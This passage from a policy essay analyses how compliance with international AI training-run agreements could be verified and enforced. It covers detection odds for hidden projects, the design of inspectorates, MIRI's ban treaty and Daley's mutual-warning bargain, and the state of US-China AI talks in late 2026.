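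Inspectors who find one small site may not be able to prove that it is part of a larger training run. If they can, its records and connections may lead them to the other sites. Training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some sites, so Rahman advises inspecting the whole suspected network at the same time.

### How long a project could stay hidden

No single method is likely to find a well-hidden project, but a violator has to escape all of them. Suppose that in any year supply records have a 30% chance of exposing it, satellite and power data 20%, financial records 10%, foreign intelligence 25% and the project's own staff 15%. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

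1 − (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.85) = 68%

By the deterrence condition, this would stop a government whose gain from success was less than about twice its loss if caught.

Those percentages are averages over many possible hiding places, but the violator chooses one. If the government filled an old military site with chips before the agreement began, supply records, satellite images and financial records could all miss it because the purchases and building work are long past. That would leave only intelligence and staff, and the chance of detection would fall to 36%. This deters a government only if its gain is less than about 57% of its loss.

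MIRI argues that supplier audits, satellite images, inspections and whistleblowers would together make large projects hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that how hard depends on what intelligence agencies can do with all these methods at once, which is difficult to judge from public information. The secret weapons programmes in Iraq, Iran and the Soviet Union were exposed at a rate of about 7% a year, which gives a rough lower estimate of the yearly chance of detection.

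| Time the project must stay hidden | At 68% a year | At 36% a year | At 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 43% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 years | 90% | 59% | 14% |

Even the strongest monitoring considered here has almost no chance of catching a six-day run on 50,000 hidden chips once it has started. Inspectors have to catch the project earlier, while somebody is collecting the chips and preparing the building. A run scattered across many sites is easier to detect because it lasts so long. Rahman's 34 sites would take two years, and finishing in six months would require at least 137.

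## Negotiating an inspection agreement for AI

To catch a secret AI project while it is still acquiring chips, inspectors would need the right to count chips at the factory, keep equipment in data centres and enter undeclared buildings. Only governments can grant those rights, and they would first have to agree on who employs the inspectors, which activities to limit and what a violator would lose.

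### Whose inspectors

The Alva Myrdal Centre, at Uppsala University in Sweden, has a database of past arms control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 arms control specialists and students spent two days working out what the designers of an AI treaty could learn from such data. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares who does the inspecting under 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. In some treaties the members inspect one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at each other's missile factories. Other treaties set up a new inspectorate, such as the OPCW, or give the job to an existing one, such as the IAEA.

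In treaties between two countries, an institution's inspectors do the work only 4.9% of the time, and the members inspect each other the rest of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution does it 47.4% of the time. (These percentages are consistent with three out of 61 mechanisms in two-country treaties and 18 out of 38 in larger ones.) Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. Hundreds of governments would struggle to coordinate visits to one another, and a neutral body's reports would be harder to dismiss as political.

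The reasoning is sound, but the historical support for it is modest. Over half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use an institution's inspectors. The average treaty contributes three mechanisms, so the 99 mechanisms are far from independent cases. The counts also show what governments were willing to sign, which may not be what would have detected cheating.

Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from a rival government. The IAEA uses cameras and seals, and the nuclear test-ban organisation has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take this as a model for AI, with continuous monitoring of computing first and site visits as a backstop. But the available technology may explain the pattern as well as the type of inspector does, because seismometers can record explosions from far away. No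 instrument can yet detect a training run from a similar distance.

They propose three layers:

- A Global AI Monitoring Network collects data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with whatever information companies volunteer.
- Inspectors visit sites when the network finds an anomaly or a member asks, and visit the largest sites routinely.
- Certain anomalies trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

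No government is publicly known to have demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the automatic trigger is a good way to avoid that problem. But it would have to produce very few false alarms. If the network monitored 1,000 sites and each produced one false anomaly every two years, it would trigger 500 inspections a year. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. If they worked in teams of five, each team would have to finish an inspection about every two weeks, with no time left for routine visits.

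Hiring inspectors would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors at the developers' rates would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. The chips in a single data centre with 100,000 H100s cost ten times the upper figure, so governments could afford these salaries, though they have often been reluctant to pay for inspectors. The OPCW makes its inspectors leave after seven years, and an AI inspectorate that copied this rule would keep losing the people who knew its equipment best.

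National technical means would still matter. In the database, all ten clauses that forbid interfering with them and all seven that ban concealment come from two-country treaties. A similar clause in a multilateral AI treaty might forbid governments from disguising a data centre's cooling equipment.

Other proposals take the IAEA as their model. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every mental task. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. OpenAI's version would inspect systems, require audits and could restrict how developers deployed a model. It would go further than the IAEA, which cannot give orders to a plant's staff, and would have some of the powers of control that governments refused to give an international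 body in the 1940s. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would keep the IAEA out of AI and base a new organisation on the OPCW, which has more experience with private industry.

### A ban led by two countries

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the main role to the United States and China. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit other powers later. A technical body would coordinate the inspections, and the two governments would also keep checking on each other by their own means.

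The drafters start with the United States and China because neither can stop the AI race alone. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The drafters would therefore offer other governments security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and sanction some of those that refused.

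| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using known methods only |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |

Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a single unmonitored cluster of that size could pass the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 18 days, but working alone it would need about five years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

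The limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but nobody would be allowed to train another at that scale. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The drafters expect the treaty might have to last for decades, and they concede that governments don't yet have the political will for it. They propose to start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the restrictions in stages.

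The treaty's main weakness is that it leaves the chips in place. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit in seven hours. A violator would probably want a much larger run, but even 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 29 days. The drafters acknowledge this and estimate that if governments dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and rely instead on strong verification and governments' willingness to enforce the treaty. Verification could expose an open breakout within hours, but governments have almost never responded to a violation within a month.

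### Declaring large runs

A less ambitious agreement might be easier to sign. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers one in *Proving the Negative* (2026). Under it, the United States and China could train models of any size, as long as they declared large runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He calls this a weaker bargain than a limit on what AI can do, but it would spare each government some unpleasant surprises.

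National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that are hard to alter without being noticed. A secretariat run jointly by both governments would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for managed access if it found discrepancies. The governments would decide beforehand what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. They would also need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

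| | Ban on large runs | Mutual warning |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful training | Up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Any size, if declared |
| A violation | Training above the limit | Training above the threshold in secret |
| Who checks | A technical body, plus each government | A joint secretariat, plus each government |
| What a government gives up | More capable models | Surprise |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then disruption | More inspection, then loss of market access |

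The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) objects that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete through computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a reasonable objection to treating a model like a missile. It is weaker against Daley's proposal, which caps nothing. Inspectors can also count some of the resources NIPP lists, such as chips.

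Daley's bargain is also useful only in a narrow range of cases. A government gains from exchanging warnings if it expects both sides to keep developing AI, doubts that a small lead will last, and would find an emergency effort to catch up very expensive. If a large lead could bring a lasting advantage, the country behind would welcome the warning, but the country ahead would have no reason to give it. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that the two governments' interests overlap enough for a deal.

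### When better monitoring reveals more

Coe and Vaynman's warning that inspectors may learn things useful in a war applies to both kinds of agreement. Daley adds that better monitoring technology can make this problem worse, because software that detects a forbidden training run can also be used to extract other information from the same data.

Two governments can each act reasonably and still move further from agreement. Suppose each data centre reports its chip use every week. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications to estimate when the next model would be ready, or how quickly the country could move its chips to military work. The inspected government therefore agrees to report only every three months. A 29-day run could now start and finish between two reports, so the rival asks for sensors on the network. These would reveal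 even more, and the inspected government also has to consider what a future AI system might extract from the stored recordings.

Domestic politics can speed this up. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a test ban seized on the possibility that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents assumed the conditions that most favoured a cheat and argued that any remaining chance of cheating made the ban unacceptable. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about training spread across many sites or more efficient algorithms. If governments then demanded more intrusive inspections, the fear of spying would grow again.

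Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to build the monitoring system so that the evidence of compliance is separate from everything else. He wants the inspected government to be able to verify what the equipment collected, what the inspectors kept and whom they told, rather than rely on the inspectors' promise to ignore what they see. Before installing a monitoring system, technicians would test how much it reveals over many queries and in combination with other data. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that anyone could do this for a large data centre against a hostile government.

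Optimists reply that sensors and automated analysis let governments check more while intruding less. Daley agrees but considers this argument incomplete. A more specific option is to use cryptography, so that a trusted cluster can report only "pass" or "fail". This protects the data behind each result, but it can't limit what a rival learns by combining the results with its own intelligence.

Mutual warning has a further difficulty, which Daley doesn't discuss, in that the declaration itself contains sensitive information. If a government declares that it will start a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s on 1 March, its rival can work out that the model will be ready around 30 March. Both governments would have agreed to share that much, but in this respect a warning agreement reveals more than a ban, even though it is the weaker bargain. Under a ban, a developer could in principle prove that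 it had trained nothing above the limit without revealing anything about its smaller runs.

The cycle Daley describes is possible but not inevitable. At Votkinsk, the Americans accepted a sensor that kept the permitted missile's design secret, and they didn't go on to demand entry to the workshops. Rival intelligence agencies can also learn a good deal from satellites and job advertisements already, so a narrow report may reveal few additional secrets. MIRI accepts leaks of sensitive information under its draft treaty because it thinks a race would be far more dangerous. The proposed Global AI Monitoring Network looks harder to defend on this point, since continuous data on power and cloud use is broad and would be difficult to filter.

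To deal with exaggerated doubts, Daley wants the two sides to test possible ways of cheating together, under conditions agreed in advance, and to publish how uncertain the results are. Experts would keep the details secret to avoid giving violators a manual. An international Group of Scientific Experts did similar work on a nuclear test ban before governments agreed to one. That work took two decades, and an AI version would have to be much faster.

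### What a violator would lose

Cutting off the supply of chips is the penalty most specific to AI. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation should certify countries with adequate AI rules and that its members should refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a government that gets no new chips for a year ends up with a quarter of the computing power it would have had. But it keeps the chips it already has, and can finish a large training run on them long before the shortage limits what it can do.

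The penalty also works poorly between the United States and China. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withdraw. It could sell more and threaten to stop, but then China would have a larger stock of chips to use if it broke the agreement. China also argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

Sanctions could reach further into the economy. Nicholas Miller's study of nuclear proliferation found that the threat of American sanctions worked best on countries that depended on the United States, and China depends on it less than Taiwan did. Sanctions would also hurt the country imposing them, as Iklé warned. The two governments already use trade restrictions against each other in other disputes. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,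 their current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. If it lapsed and tariffs rose anyway, the threat of more tariffs would do little to deter a breach of an AI agreement. A council whose main members are the United States and China would also struggle to punish either of them.

A government could instead match the breach by doing whatever the violator did. It can do this at once and without allies. Iklé thought this too weak, because the violator would only return to where it started. In Gan's model, however, matching leaves the violator worse off by 1.5, because an open race is worse for both countries than the agreement. That holds only if the violator also sees the race as dangerous. Under a warning agreement, matching means the injured government stops declaring its own runs, so the violator loses only the warnings. In 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in New START,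 the United States tried something similar by no longer telling Russia where American missiles were, but Russia did not resume its participation.

The harshest proposal is to threaten sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that rivals would disable any project that seemed about to give one state control of AI, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly let members go beyond sanctions to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a superintelligence project.

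Unlike sanctions, sabotage could deny the violator the model, and it doesn't need a Security Council vote. But it has to happen before training ends, because a finished model fits on a few storage devices and an attack on the data centre would not destroy the copies. An attack could also start a war, possibly over a false alarm. If officials ordered an attack whenever they were 80% sure of a violation, one attack in five would hit a country that had complied.

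The threat also makes inspections harder to negotiate. A government that expects attacks on its data centres has a reason to hide them, because it will fear that a list of their locations would be used to choose targets. Iran raised similar fears after the strikes of 2025, and inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium. After an attack on data centres, inspectors would have to work out which chips had survived, although bombs might destroy chips more thoroughly than they destroyed Iran's programme.

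Daley prefers penalties that rise in steps, from more inspections to a suspension of market access. Governments are more likely to carry out a small penalty, so it may deter minor cheating better than a large one that nobody expects them to impose. He also wants monitoring throughout the training run and a quick way to challenge suspicious activity. He argues that if inspectors discover a violation after the violator has trained and copied the model, the discovery provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

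### A government that expects a lasting lead

None of these penalties matters to a government that expects its lead to protect it from them. Suppose a lasting lead is worth 100 to it, and it keeps the lead and escapes any penalty unless other governments find the project in time and stop it. With P as the chance of timely detection and R as the chance that the response stops the project, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of more than

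100 × (1 − P × R) / (P × R)

| Chance of timely detection | Penalty needed if the response works 10% of the time | 50% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,900 | 300 | 122 |
| 90% | 1,011 | 122 | 23 |
| 99% | 910 | 102 | 12 |

Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% barely helps if the response usually fails. At each of these three detection rates, raising the chance of an effective response from 10% to 90% cuts the penalty needed for deterrence by more than nine tenths.

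Sanctions and a chip embargo make the penalty larger, but they rarely stop a training run that takes a month. The other country can prevent a lasting lead by matching the breach only if it is close enough behind to catch up. Sabotage might stop the run. Switching off the chips would also stop it, but an inspectorate could do that only if the agreement had given it the power. If P × R is close to zero, no penalty is large enough to deter a breach. The practical alternative is to make the lead less valuable or slower to reach, for example by keeping fewer chips ready for use.

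A government is even harder to deter if it fears that its rival will cheat. Suppose it thinks that if it complies, there is a 20% chance that the rival will gain the lasting lead, which would be a loss of 100 for the government. Compliance is then worth −20 instead of zero. If the government believes it can remove this danger by cheating first, and the penalty is 100, P × R has to exceed 60% instead of 50% to deter it. Inspections that convince the government that its rival is complying lower this threshold again, so assurance and deterrence support each other.

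A government this confident in its lead might refuse to sign, as Daley expects of a leader that thinks its advantage will last. Its rivals would at least learn something from the refusal. A country slightly behind has more reason to sign and then cheat, because a pause by the leader gives it time to catch up.

### Where governments stood in November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on AI. The American summary announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese summary was vaguer, mentioning further talks on AI's potential benefits and risks, cooperation against misuse, and the principle that people must keep control of the technology. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither the talks nor the channel includes verification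 or enforcement. It describes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to make rivals less secretive and help them communicate.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Such an exchange might lead to the joint technical work Daley wants. But letting a rival check how many chips trained a model is very different from testing one's own model at home.

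Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden about the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be extremely hard to verify, because a satellite can't show whether an officer considered a target or merely approved what the software suggested.

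Two experts had tried to make such promises more precise in September in *Advancing human control of military AI*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

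AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) uses the IAEA's term "safeguards" for proposals that consist of rules of conduct and a hotline, with no accounting for chips or training runs. The hotline might not work. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days or longer. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes three days, so it could finish before China answered a call about it.

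China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons, while in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies divide the work. The Chinese officials responsible for AI are therefore used to thinking about verification, though this doesn't mean they would accept inspectors.

Trump has ruled out anything like an international regulator for now. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump would not accept MIRI's treaty, but he might accept an agreement between two governments to declare large runs, since that would not limit what American companies could build.

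The US government's arrangement with American companies is no substitute for an inspection agreement. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so it carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks it, and an American company's auditor would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

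Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. They still disagree about American restrictions on AI chips, and The Straits Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Negotiators would need Nvidia's production and sales records to count the world's AI chips, and the scandal will make both governments warier about who sees them.
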